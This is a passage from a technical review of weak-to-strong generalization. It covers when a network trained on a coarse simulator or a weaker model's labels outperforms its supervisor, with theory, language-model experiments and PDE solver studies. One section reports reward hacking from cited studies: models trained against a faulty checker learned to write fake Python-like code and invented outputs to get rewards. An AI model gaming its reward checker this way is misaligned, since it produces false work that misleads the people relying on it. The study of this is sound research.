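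Charikar and colleagues saw this reversal when they made the larger network the supervisor. The misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy almost exactly. The same thing happened with the original small supervisor and large student when both had little pretraining data. The larger network had learned worse features than the smaller one, so Charikar and colleagues argue that the model with better features should count as the strong one.

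Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for linear students, meaning students whose output changes in proportion when the labels change. For a student that fits its labels as closely as it can, without regularization, they split the supervisor's error into a part $e_1$ that the student can represent and a part $e_2$ that it cannot. If $A$ is the mean-square error the student would have with perfect labels, then

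$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_1\|^2 + \|e_2\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_1\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the mean square. The student beats its supervisor when $\|e_2\|^2$ is larger than $A$. The formula requires unlimited labels, but it doesn't require the supervisor's errors to be random, independent or zero on average, so it applies to a simulator.

If the student can represent the truth, $A$ is zero, and the copying coefficient is the share of the supervisor's mean-square error that the student can represent. For the straight-line student trained between 0 and 1, this share is 0.44. The student's mean-square error is therefore 44% of the supervisor's, and its root-mean-square error is about 66% ($\sqrt{0.44} \approx 0.66$).

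### Choosing a simulator by what the student inherits

The formula suggests that the most accurate low-fidelity simulator may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai show that supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 can leave the student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the larger part of their error.

The choice matters when engineers combine several simulators. Suppose supervisor B's error doubles, so its mean-square error is 0.12, compared with 0.03 for supervisor A. The most accurate mixture of their labels gives A a weight of 80% and B 20%. A straight-line student trained on this mixture inherits 80% of A's error, but it would have learned the correct answer from B alone, even though B is less accurate. Li and Cai prove that weights chosen for the supervisors' own accuracy can be worse for the student by an arbitrarily large factor,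 once the error $A$ is subtracted.

Li and Cai use only constructed data in their tests. When they gave the supervisors' errors more structure, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student fell from 0.70 to 0.34. They leave open how often this happens in practice.

Unlabelled data isn't enough to determine which supervisor is best. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical inputs, supervisors and students. In one, the student's mean-square error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower.

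Knowing how a supervisor produces its labels can help. If engineers knew that supervisor A always multiplies the truth by 1.3, they could divide by 1.3. Li and Cai analyse supervisors that apply known linear rules to the truth, and find that one can recover all of the truth from the labels except the parts that every rule erases.

A few correct labels can also be enough to choose the weights. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ correct labels, the expected extra error from choosing the wrong weights is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, however large the student is. Engineers could get these labels from a few high-fidelity runs. This may be a sensible way to build an emulator, a network trained to reproduce a simulator's output with less computation. But it would break the rule against using the hidden reference in training or tuning.

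### What a partly trained student copies

Li and Cai's formula describes a student that has finished learning. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows a linear student during training. It divides the student's features into directions, which are combinations of features that vary independently of one another. Gradient descent learns the directions with the most variation first, as it did with $x$ in the early-stopping example.

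Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the student's error. The bound includes the supervisor's error in full in directions the student has already learned, but much less of it in directions the student has not yet learned. Longer training therefore teaches the student more of the truth and also more of the supervisor's error. A low-fidelity simulator would make a good supervisor if its errors lay mostly in directions the student learns late.

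They also show that if the supervisor's features cannot express part of the truth that the student could have learned, the student ends up worse than if it had trained on correct labels. More data from the same supervisor won't fix this. The pendulum simulator without friction seems to be a similar case, if the student can represent friction.

Other theoretical work finds that early stopping and regularization can help. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student can beat its supervisor if training stops before it learns the supervisor's errors. Moniri and Hassani showed that a student can make up for a supervisor's insufficient regularization if it is regularized more strongly.

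### Guarantees that need noise

Several theorems guarantee that the student will outperform its supervisor, but only when the supervisor's error comes from noise in its own training. Wu and colleagues assume that both models can express the truth completely, that the truth lies in only a few directions, and that the supervisor is wrong only because it learned from a limited number of noisy examples. Given enough labels, the student then has a lower expected error than its supervisor. With the best stopping time, PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor's training set grows.

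This guarantee does not carry over to a deterministic simulator. A trained supervisor, like a simulator, gives the same wrong label every time for the same input, so the student can't average the error away in either case. Under the guarantee, the student outperforms the supervisor because noise spreads the supervisor's error over many directions, and the student learns only a few of them fully. The guarantee also averages over many supervisors trained on different data. A simulator has a single error, and all of it may lie in directions the student learns, as supervisor A's does for both polynomial students.

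*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies training data in which a feature is linked to the right answer without being the reason for it. For example, photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to recognize the background. This looks like a source of systematic error, but the theory again assumes that the supervisor and the student can both express the truth. Every term in its formulas for their errors is multiplied by the variance of the noise in the supervisor's training labels. Without that noise, both errors would be zero and the student would have nothing to improve.

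The theory shows that mismatched data can cancel the student's advantage. In the example, cows in deserts would be a minority group. If this group makes up the same share of the supervisor's and the student's training data, the student always outperforms the supervisor given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than the supervisor even with unlimited labels. In one case from Liu and colleagues, the minority group makes up 40% of the supervisor's data and 10% of the student's, and the student does worse if the two groups are different enough.

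The same pattern held for real image models on four datasets. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced images, giving the student more balanced ones reduced its advantage. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. For simulators, the theory at most gives a reason to check whether the training inputs fall within the range the low-fidelity simulator was designed for.

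*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) shows that a student classifier able to imitate its supervisor perfectly does not always do so. The supervisor has so little training data that its labels are barely better than random guesses. As the number of these labels grows, the student can go from guessing to almost perfect accuracy.

The student in this case has more features than labels, and the correct direction stands out more strongly in its features than in the supervisor's. It only has to get the category right, whereas a network that predicts a fluid's velocity must also get the magnitude right. The result doesn't cover a fixed simulator error either, because the supervisor's errors come from having too few training examples.

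### Limited labels and limited features

Zeinalpour and Najafi ask whether a student can outperform its supervisor without early stopping, regularization or a more powerful model. They first give both the same $p$ input variables and the same training method. If the student has fewer than $p$ labels, it can learn only part of what the supervisor learned, so it loses some of the truth and some of the supervisor's error. If the input variables all vary equally, it loses both in the same proportion and can't outperform the supervisor. It can do so if a few variables vary much more than the others.

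In simulations with 400 variables and a supervisor trained on 200 noisy examples, the student overtook its supervisor at about 17 labels. With 400 labels or more, it would have become a copy of its supervisor. Much of the student's advantage again comes from the supervisor's noise. In one setting that Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse, the number of labels the student needs to outperform its supervisor grows without limit as the noise approaches zero.

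Their other model is closer to a low-fidelity simulator because it has no noise. The supervisor has unlimited correct data but too few features, so all of its error comes from what those features cannot represent. In one example, only 20 of 400 variables affect the answer, and the supervisor has 16 random features while the student has 320. The formulas predict that the student will beat the supervisor with between about 45 and 143 labels, do worse than it with somewhat more, and beat it again with any number above about 650.

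With plenty of labels, the student outperforms the supervisor because 320 features are too few to reproduce everything the supervisor does with 400 variables. A student with more than 400 features and more than 400 labels would copy the supervisor exactly. Labels from a low-fidelity simulator take little computation, so engineers will usually have plenty of them. The student's structure would then have to prevent it from learning the simulator's error.

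Even this model doesn't guarantee success with a particular simulator. Its formulas average over supervisors with randomly drawn features, so they describe a typical supervisor. A particular solver's error may be of a kind that the student learns easily.

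## What language-model experiments show about supervisor errors

Supervisors that are wrong equally often can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues showed this in an appendix to the study that introduced weak-to-strong generalization, by keeping label accuracy fixed and changing which labels were wrong. Earlier research on noisy labels had distinguished uniform random errors from errors that depend on the input, and Burns and colleagues applied that distinction to weak-to-strong generalization.

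### Errors the student can copy exactly

The first experiment uses SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions. Each question comes with a proposed answer, which a model must classify as correct or incorrect. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activity as a list of numbers for each question. They trained linear probes on these lists. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the proposed answer as correct if the total is high enough.

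The supervisors were probes that could use only the first part of the list, while the students could use more of it. A student could therefore copy its supervisor perfectly by giving the extra numbers a weight of zero. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with true labels, then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

The students barely outperformed their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors on far more test questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied many of the mistakes. The copying wasn't quite complete, probably because the students had limited data and were lightly regularized.

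In contrast, students trained on randomly flipped labels of the same accuracy became much more accurate than those labels, because nothing in a question predicts whether its label is flipped.

In a third version, the labels came from a probe that used 300 numbers, and Burns and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random. A student that could use the whole list of numbers ended up about as accurate as the probe's labels had been before the flips. It had removed most of the random noise but kept the systematic errors, so it was more accurate than its labels but had learned little beyond what the probe had. A student trained on a simulator with both kinds of error could likewise outperform its labels mainly by removing the random errors.

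These results fit the theory that a student inherits only the errors it can represent. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

For the second experiment, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate as the small model. If the small model got 70% of the questions right, 30% of the labels in each set were wrong.

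| Set of labels | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak model | The ones the small model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompt | Those of the longest questions |
| Shortest prompt | Those of the shortest questions |
| Ceiling unconfident | Those the strong ceiling is least sure about |
| Ceiling confidently correct | Those the strong ceiling gets right with the most confidence |

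PGR and the course of training both varied widely between the label sets. With the weak model's labels, students often improved at first and then started to learn the weak model's errors. The confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own predictions, reduced this later learning of errors. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster. When the wrong labels were assigned at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

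A likely reason is that length is easy to detect. A student that can already answer the questions can match every label just by learning to reverse its answers to questions above a certain length. No such rule exists for random flips. The weak model's errors seem to fall in between, because they depend on the question but in a complicated way.

The last two sets depend on which questions are difficult for the large model. If the ceiling is uncertain about a question, the student probably is too, and a wrong label there conflicts little with what the student has already learned. In the final set, the wrong labels are on the questions where they conflict most with what a capable student has learned.

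Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose errors that give a high PGR, since random noise is enough. It is harder to choose errors like the ones people would make when supervising a superhuman model.

### Copying more as training goes on

In the main experiments of Burns and colleagues, students overfitted before they had seen any example twice, whereas overfitting usually means memorizing training examples after seeing them many times. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). The student was learning a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes and applying it to new examples. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually rose throughout.

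The language tasks showed the same pattern, but the confidence loss reduced it. When the weak and strong models differed most in size, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 percentage points under plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later reported similar behaviour in mathematics, where strong students overfit to wrong labels. Removing wrong labels can be counterproductive, because the questions that remain may be too poor to prepare the student for hard ones. The paper's method improves both the labels and the questions. It was tested on three series of language models and reached a PGR of 100% on some models.

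Oh, Song and Yun's *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a simple image-style network supervising a more flexible one. When data were plentiful, the student corrected some of the wrong labels early in training, but they observed that training for too long could then make the student worse. This is the same rise and fall as in the language models, in a setting simple enough to study mathematically.

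### How often student and supervisor agree

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and the student gets 75% right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 52.5% of the questions and both wrong on 7.5%, so they would agree on 60%. If they instead agree on 85%, they must both be wrong on 20%. The student, though more accurate, then repeats two thirds of its supervisor's mistakes.

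With plain fine-tuning, agreement between student and supervisor was high for every task and model size. It was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with its supervisor's labels.

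More surprisingly, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels and Burns and colleagues did not use early stopping in this comparison. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble learning the errors of smaller pretrained models from limited data. Other researchers had already noticed that networks are bad at reproducing each other's outputs, even when they have enough capacity to do so.

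The result doesn't clearly show how much students copy their supervisors' errors, because on a yes-or-no question any student that disagrees with a wrong label is right. Larger students may have disagreed more often because they knew more of the answers, and smaller ones may have made some of the same mistakes independently. Comparing each student with a model of the same size trained on correct labels would help to distinguish copied errors from those the student would have made anyway.

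Poor copying may also explain why regularization helped so little in these experiments. Burns and colleagues tried several forms, including stronger penalties on large weights and limits on how much training could change each layer, and found no significant improvement. They point out that regularization could matter more for students that fit the weak labels well. A network trained on a simulator may fit them well, so the negative result is not a good reason to leave regularization out of a simulator test.

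### Making copying easy

If students in the main experiments did well partly because they were bad at copying the supervisor, a student that copied easily should do worse. Burns and colleagues tested this by writing the supervisor's answer into every prompt, which ended with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same text with "incorrect", depending on the supervisor's label.

| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, label in the prompt |
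|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The student no longer had to predict its supervisor's mistakes, because it could read them from the prompt. The confidence loss still improved results on several tasks, but on most tasks it failed too.

This extreme case has a close counterpart in simulation. In some hybrid methods, a network receives a coarse solver's output and learns to correct it. If that same output were also the training label, the network could match every label by returning its input unchanged. In a weak-to-strong test, the student's input therefore shouldn't contain the output that its supervisor would give as the label.

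### When the supervisor checks answers

The nearest recent extension of the six-label comparison uses reinforcement learning. The student generates answers, a program called the checker accepts or rejects each one, and training reinforces the accepted answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums with several decimal numbers, for which a correct checker is easy to write. They introduced different kinds of error into the checker.

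Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format also only delayed learning, because the students learned to avoid that format.

Accepting wrong answers did more lasting harm. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct value. By about step 50 it was accepting almost everything the students wrote, which left them little to learn from, and they stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted answers to cover only answers that were too high or only answers that were too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the students ended up worse, probably because it kept pushing their answers in one direction. Some simulators, such as the square-root program, also always err in the same direction.

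Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and also concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They cite two checkers tested by Egashira and colleagues. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the students' accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The first group of students learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, while the second mostly put "Certainly" in front of normal reasoning.

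Random errors aren't always harmless. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, close to the 76% it scored without flips, but a different model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

The worst of these failures shouldn't happen with a simulator that labels a fixed set of inputs, because the student can't influence the labels. In reinforcement learning, a student can change its answers until the checker makes a mistake in its favour. Gupta and Joshi treat errors tied to particular inputs, which the student can't trigger, as a separate case. Such errors gradually reduce accuracy or do only limited damage, and are probably a better guide to what a low-fidelity simulator would do.

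### Similar models gain less

The experiments above changed the supervisor's errors on purpose. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead compared real pairs of models whose mistakes overlapped to different degrees. It paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks.

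Before this training, they measured how similar each student was to its supervisor. Their measure adjusts agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two models that get 70% and 75% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 60% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is $(0.8-0.6)/(1-0.6) = 0.5$. A similarity of 0 means they agree only as often as two unrelated models with the same accuracies would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

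Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Some of this reflects differences in accuracy, since a student has more to learn from a supervisor that is much better at the task. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which was still statistically significant but accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

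On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy, below their supervisors' 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' accuracy to 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for training on true labels. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues also looked at the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student could answer after training on true labels. The weakly supervised student got 71.9% of these right. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on true labels got wrong, the weakly supervised student scored 42.2%, which they take as evidence that it also learned new knowledge from its supervisor. Some of those correct answers may be luck, especially if the questions have only two possible answers.

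Goel and colleagues stress that their result is a correlation. To show that similarity causes the smaller gain, they would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which is hard with language models. It should be easier with simulators, because engineers can choose two shortcuts whose errors are about the same size but differ in shape, and train identical students on each. The similarity measure won't work for a network that starts from random weights, because the network's outputs mean nothing before training.

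### What this predicts for simulators

A low-fidelity simulator's errors look much more like the easily copied kind than like random flips. The simulator's error is a fixed function of the input, so similar inputs have similar errors wherever that function is smooth. For example, the square-root program's error is 0.5 for an input of 4 and about 0.525 for an input of 4.1, so a student that fits the label for 4 has learned most of the error for 4.1. Random flips don't have this pattern, because a flip on one question doesn't help predict whether the next label is flipped.

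Numerical labels also give the student more information to copy. The SciQ students had 13,000 labels, each either "correct" or "incorrect". The Burgers network had only 500 training samples, but each label contained 60 velocities, for a total of 30,000 numbers. Engineers can produce many more labels by running the low-fidelity simulator again.

A student should therefore improve little on a low-fidelity simulator for inputs similar to its training data. Larger students may also copy more of the simulator's error, the opposite of what Burns and colleagues found. Their students could draw on pretraining when a label was wrong, but a network that starts from random weights has only the labels and its inductive bias.

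The prediction is less certain where the error changes suddenly, as it can near a shock, because a small network may be unable to reproduce the error there. The prediction also doesn't extend to inputs outside the training range, where students that fit their labels equally well can give very different answers, as the two square-root students did.

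## When a network trained on a coarse solver beats it

Koehler and Thuerey start with equations simple enough that they can calculate exactly when a student will beat the solver it was trained on. They then test whether neural networks show the same effect.

### How a coarse solver treats a wave

The first equation is advection,

$$u_t + c\,u_x = 0$$

in which a pattern $u$ moves at constant speed $c$ without changing shape. The right end of the grid joins up with the left, so whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. Koehler and Thuerey describe the speed with a parameter $\gamma_1$. At $\gamma_1 = -3$, the pattern moves three grid cells to the right in each time step, so the correct new value at each point is the old value three cells to its left.

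The low-fidelity solver is implicit, meaning that it calculates slopes from the new values, which it doesn't know yet. At this speed, the new values have to satisfy

$$4u_i^{\text{new}} - 3u_{i-1}^{\text{new}} = u_i^{\text{old}}$$

at every point $i$. On a long grid, solving these equations gives

$$u_i^{\text{new}} = 0.25\,u_i^{\text{old}} + 0.19\,u_{i-1}^{\text{old}} + 0.14\,u_{i-2}^{\text{old}} + 0.11\,u_{i-3}^{\text{old}} + \dots$$

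where each weight is three quarters of the one before. The solver therefore takes a weighted average of old values instead of copying the one three cells away. The average distance works out at exactly three cells, so a very long wave moves at almost the right speed and keeps most of its height. In a short wave, the solver averages peaks with troughs and flattens both.

Any pattern on the grid is a sum of waves, and the solver acts on each wave separately. A complex number called the multiplier describes what happens to a wave in one step. Its size is the factor by which the wave's height changes, and its angle gives the distance the wave moves. The multiplier depends on the relative mode $\phi$, which is 1 divided by the number of grid cells per wavelength. Moving one cell to the left multiplies a wave's value by $e^{-i2\pi\phi}$, so the exact multiplier $\alpha$ and the solver's multiplier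 $r$ are

$$\alpha(\phi) = e^{-i6\pi\phi}, \qquad r(\phi) = \frac{1}{4-3e^{-i2\pi\phi}}$$

The exact multiplier always has size 1 because the wave keeps its height. For a wave eight cells long ($\phi = 1/8$), the solver's multiplier has size 0.353, so the wave loses almost two thirds of its height in one step. It also moves about 1.1 cells instead of three.

### A student with two parameters

The student calculates each new value from the old value at the same point and the one to its left:

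$$u_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_0\,u_i^{\text{old}} + \theta_1\,u_{i-1}^{\text{old}}$$

Suppose it trains only on waves of eight cells. It matches the solver's labels perfectly if

$$\theta_0 + \theta_1 e^{-i\pi/4} = \frac{1}{4-3e^{-i\pi/4}}$$

The real and imaginary parts give two equations for the two parameters, and the solution is $\theta_0 \approx -0.030$ and $\theta_1 \approx 0.374$. The student has learned to move every pattern about one cell to the right and shrink it to a little over a third of its height.

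The table shows the results of applying this student to other waves for one step. The correct height is always 1. The height ratio is the student's error in height divided by the solver's, and the full ratio also includes error in the wave's position.

| Cells per wavelength | Relative mode | Solver's height | Student's height | Height ratio | Full ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/16 | 0.595 | 0.346 | 1.61 | 1.51 |
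| 8 (training) | 1/8 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.78 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.143 | 0.404 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The student predicts wave height less accurately than the solver for waves longer than the training wave, and more accurately for shorter ones. Koehler and Thuerey call the advantage on shorter waves forward superiority, because those waves are higher modes than the one the student trained on. The solver flattens short waves more than long ones. The student is too simple to reproduce this, so it shrinks every wave by roughly the amount it learned from the eight-cell training wave.

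For waves four cells long, whether the student beats the solver depends on the error measure. The exact solution moves the wave three cells, the student about 1.05 and the solver about 0.41, so the student is closer on distance as well as height. But the solver has the smaller full error. The wave repeats every four cells, so the student's wave, which is almost two cells behind, has its peaks about where the troughs should be. The solver's wave lines up slightly better, and because it is lower, its misplaced peaks add less error. A flat line would have a smaller full error than either.

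The student clearly outperforms its solver on two-cell waves partly by coincidence. Moving such a wave by any odd number of cells turns its peaks into troughs, so the student's shift of one cell has the same effect as the correct shift of three. If the pattern moved four cells per step, a student trained the same way would still have a height ratio of 0.71, but its full ratio would be 1.54. In this part of their study, Koehler and Thuerey derive separate ratios for height and position, which show that a student can flatten waves less than its solver. This is a weaker result than being closer to the correct solution overall.

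Better labels would not have helped this student. If it trained on exact solutions for the eight-cell wave, it would learn $\theta_0 = -1.414$ and $\theta_1 = 1$. It would get that wave exactly right but make two-cell waves 2.4 times taller with every step. On the other three waves in the table, its full error would be larger than the solver-trained student's. A student that uses values from at most one cell away can't move every pattern by three cells, whatever its labels. PGR makes no sense here, because the student trained on exact solutions is supposed to be the ceiling but does worse than the one trained on the solver.

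The advantage in height also fades over a rollout. For four-cell waves, the height ratio rises from 0.78 after one step to 0.99 after five, because by then both models have flattened the wave almost completely. Koehler and Thuerey find that the ratio approaches 1 in long rollouts, and sooner when the pattern moves faster.

They also trained on several waves at once and tested on the wave that fits five times into the domain. The ratio was 0.57 after training on the longest wave alone and 0.72 after training on the four longest. It reached 1.00 with seven waves and 2.30 with 20. More varied training data made the student worse on this test because its fit had to balance the test wave against shorter waves that the solver handles badly.

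The student has the same form as another standard solver, the explicit upwind scheme, which calculates slopes from the old values. When Koehler and Thuerey trained it on that scheme, it recovered the scheme exactly, with a ratio of 1 everywhere. They also compared the student trained on the implicit solver with the explicit scheme. At speeds of up to one cell per step, where the explicit scheme is stable, the student beat it almost only on waves shorter than four cells. An engineer working at those speeds could usually do at least as well by switching to the explicit scheme. At three cells per step, the explicit scheme is unusable because it multiplies the height of two-cell waves by five at every step.

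### Diffusion and the Poisson equation

Diffusion, such as heat spreading along a rod, makes a fairer test because the waves stay in place and only their height changes. The low-fidelity solver is again implicit, and the student is an explicit scheme with one adjustable number, $\theta$. In an example from Köhler, the strength of the diffusion is 0.5 and the multipliers are

$$\text{exact: } e^{-\pi^2\phi^2}, \qquad \text{solver: } \frac{1}{1+0.5\,(1-\cos 2\pi\phi)}, \qquad \text{student: } 1-\theta\,(1-\cos 2\pi\phi)$$

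Fitting the student at relative mode 0.15 gives $\theta \approx 0.415$. For a wave half as long as the training wave, the correct height after one step is 0.411. The solver gives 0.604 and the student 0.457, so the student's error is about a quarter of the solver's. For a wave twice as long as the training wave, the student's error is almost four times the solver's, although both errors are below 0.01.

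The student does well on the shorter wave because two errors partly cancel. An explicit scheme with the correct value, $\theta = 0.5$, flattens short waves too much and would give 0.345, while the implicit solver flattens them too little. Training on the implicit solver's labels lowers the student's $\theta$, so its result falls between those of the two schemes and is closer to the exact answer than either.

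For the Poisson equation, the pattern is largely reversed. The low-fidelity solver starts from zero and stops after $q$ corrections, by which point it has reached this fraction of the fully corrected grid solution:

$$1 - \cos^q(2\pi\phi)$$

For long waves the cosine is close to 1, so the solver has hardly begun to converge. The student learns the fraction for its training wave and applies it to every other wave.

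With two corrections and a training wave of eight cells, the student learns a fraction of one half. The solver reaches only 15% for a wave of 16 cells but 100% for a wave of four. Measured against the exact solution of the equation, the student's ratio is 0.58 for the longer wave and 1.64 for the shorter one. Koehler and Thuerey call this backward superiority. (In this example the student also wins on two-cell waves, because the second correction happens to cancel the first and returns the solver to zero.)

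In all three equations, the student wins mainly where the solver is much less accurate than it was on the training wave.

### Neural networks on the advection equation

Koehler and Thuerey then replaced the simple students with neural networks. The networks differ mainly in how far away a grid point can be and still affect a new value:

- **ConvNet:** combines each point with its neighbours, layer by layer, and reaches 11 points in each direction.
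- **Dilated ResNet:** works similarly but skips over some points, which extends its reach to 20.
- **UNet:** also processes coarser versions of the grid and reaches 29 points.
- **Fourier neural operator (FNO):** splits the state into waves and learns multipliers for the longest ones, so every point can affect every other.
- **Transformer:** compares every point with every other and has no built-in preference for neighbours.

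For the advection equation, Koehler and Thuerey trained each network on 300 examples of a single solver step, using waves that each spanned the 100-point grid once. One experiment used the implicit solver, with the wave moving three cells per step, and another used the more accurate explicit scheme, with the wave moving 0.9 cells per step. On test waves of the same kind, nearly all the networks were no more accurate than their solver after one step but became more accurate than it later in the rollout, even with the explicit scheme.

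A linear student couldn't do this, because if its multiplier for the wave equals the solver's, the two stay equal at every later step. The networks must treat the states in their own rollouts slightly differently than the solver would. In the implicit experiment, the solver's wave shrinks by about 2.3% per step and has about 31% of its height left after 50 steps. A network will beat the solver if it shrinks the wave a little less, and do worse if it shrinks it a little more. Koehler and Thuerey explain that training rewards a good next step, while the test measures a long rollout in which a network's errors may build up more slowly. This explains how a network can beat the solver, but not why nearly all of them erred in the direction that helped.

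On new inputs containing up to five different waves, only the ConvNet did as well as the theory for linear students predicts. Koehler and Thuerey attribute this to its short reach. A rule that uses only nearby values doesn't depend on how long the whole wave is, so what the ConvNet learns from a long wave may also work for shorter ones. An FNO has a separate multiplier for each wave, so training on one wave provides little information about the others. Koehler says the ResNet also succeeded on new inputs, but this claim doesn't match the paper.

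In an appendix, Koehler and Thuerey vary the ConvNet's reach. These are the superiority ratios after ten steps:

| Reach in each direction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The pattern moves three cells per step, so a network with a shorter reach doesn't receive the value it should copy. This is consistent with the ratio first dropping below 1 at a reach of three. A longer reach may also make it easier to copy the solver's blurring. The point itself and the four nearest points to its left carry 76% of the weight in the solver's average, and a reach of 11 covers 97%.

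The same appendix varies how many waves the FNO processes. The ratio after ten steps was best with two waves, at 0.59, and was 0.90 with four, 0.78 with eight and 0.88 with 12. Koehler and Thuerey conclude that extra capacity lets the network learn more of the solver's errors, but the trend is uneven.

Both sets of results are weak evidence about how the networks handle new inputs. Koehler and Thuerey label them as variations on the test with several waves, where they report in the main text that FNOs had limited success. But every ConvNet and FNO in the two tables, except those too limited to learn the task, starts with a ratio of 1.0, as one would expect if they were tested on the kind of wave they trained on.

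### Learning about shocks from smooth waves

The Burgers experiment is harder for a network, because the training data covers only the first two snapshots of each simulation and the test includes shocks. The main experiment used a UNet, and an appendix repeats it with the other four networks. The table gives the median superiority ratio over 30 training runs for each network.

| Network | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 7 | Step 10 |
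|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated ResNet | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ConvNet | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FNO | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| UNet | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.68 |

The UNet beats the solver from step 2 to step 6, is level with it at step 7 and is 11% worse by step 10. Only the ConvNet and the dilated ResNet are still ahead at step 10, when the ResNet's error is about a third smaller than the solver's. The transformer never beats the solver here, although Köhler writes that every network tested overtook its solver in long rollouts.

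The choice of training data probably explains much of the network's success. While the wave is smooth, the low-fidelity solver's single solve per step is nearly enough, because the fluid's speed changes little from one step to the next. Koehler and Thuerey found that the high-fidelity solver needs the most repetitions when the shock forms.

The labels therefore come from the part of the simulation where the low-fidelity solver is most reliable. A network can learn a nearly correct rule there and continue to apply it after the solver becomes unreliable. This improves on the solver, but it is easier than recovering the right answer from badly wrong labels. Training the same networks on later snapshots, including the solver's misplaced shocks, would show how much of the improvement remains when the labels contain these errors.

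### What the network's structure contributes

Koehler and Thuerey describe a network's inductive bias as a filter that removes the solver's structured errors. The simple students don't support the implication that a network can distinguish these errors from the correct solution. The structure that helps the advection student with short waves makes it worse than its solver on long ones, and the Poisson student has roughly the opposite problem. If these students had learned the true equation, they would beat their solvers on waves both shorter and longer than the training wave.

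Some of a network's structure encodes correct information about physics. A convolutional network applies the same rule at every point and uses only nearby values, which matches the advection equation, where the same law holds everywhere and a pattern moves a limited distance in each step. The researchers knew this and chose networks with these properties.

Köhler compares each network with the numerical method it most resembles. Convolutional networks resemble finite differences, which estimate slopes from neighbouring points. UNets resemble multigrid methods, which correct an answer on grids of different coarseness, and FNOs resemble spectral methods, which represent the solution as a sum of waves. The plain transformer did worst on the Burgers equation, possibly because it has no such counterpart or, more simply, because it was the only network not designed for a grid whose ends join up.

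According to Köhler, a student needs three things to beat its solver:

- Its inductive bias must differ from the structure of the solver's errors.
- The test must differ from the training.
- The solver must be inaccurate enough to leave room for improvement.

These three conditions are not sufficient. The student meets them all on the 16-cell advection wave but is still less accurate than the coarse solver. The difference in inductive bias also has to move the student's answers towards the correct ones.

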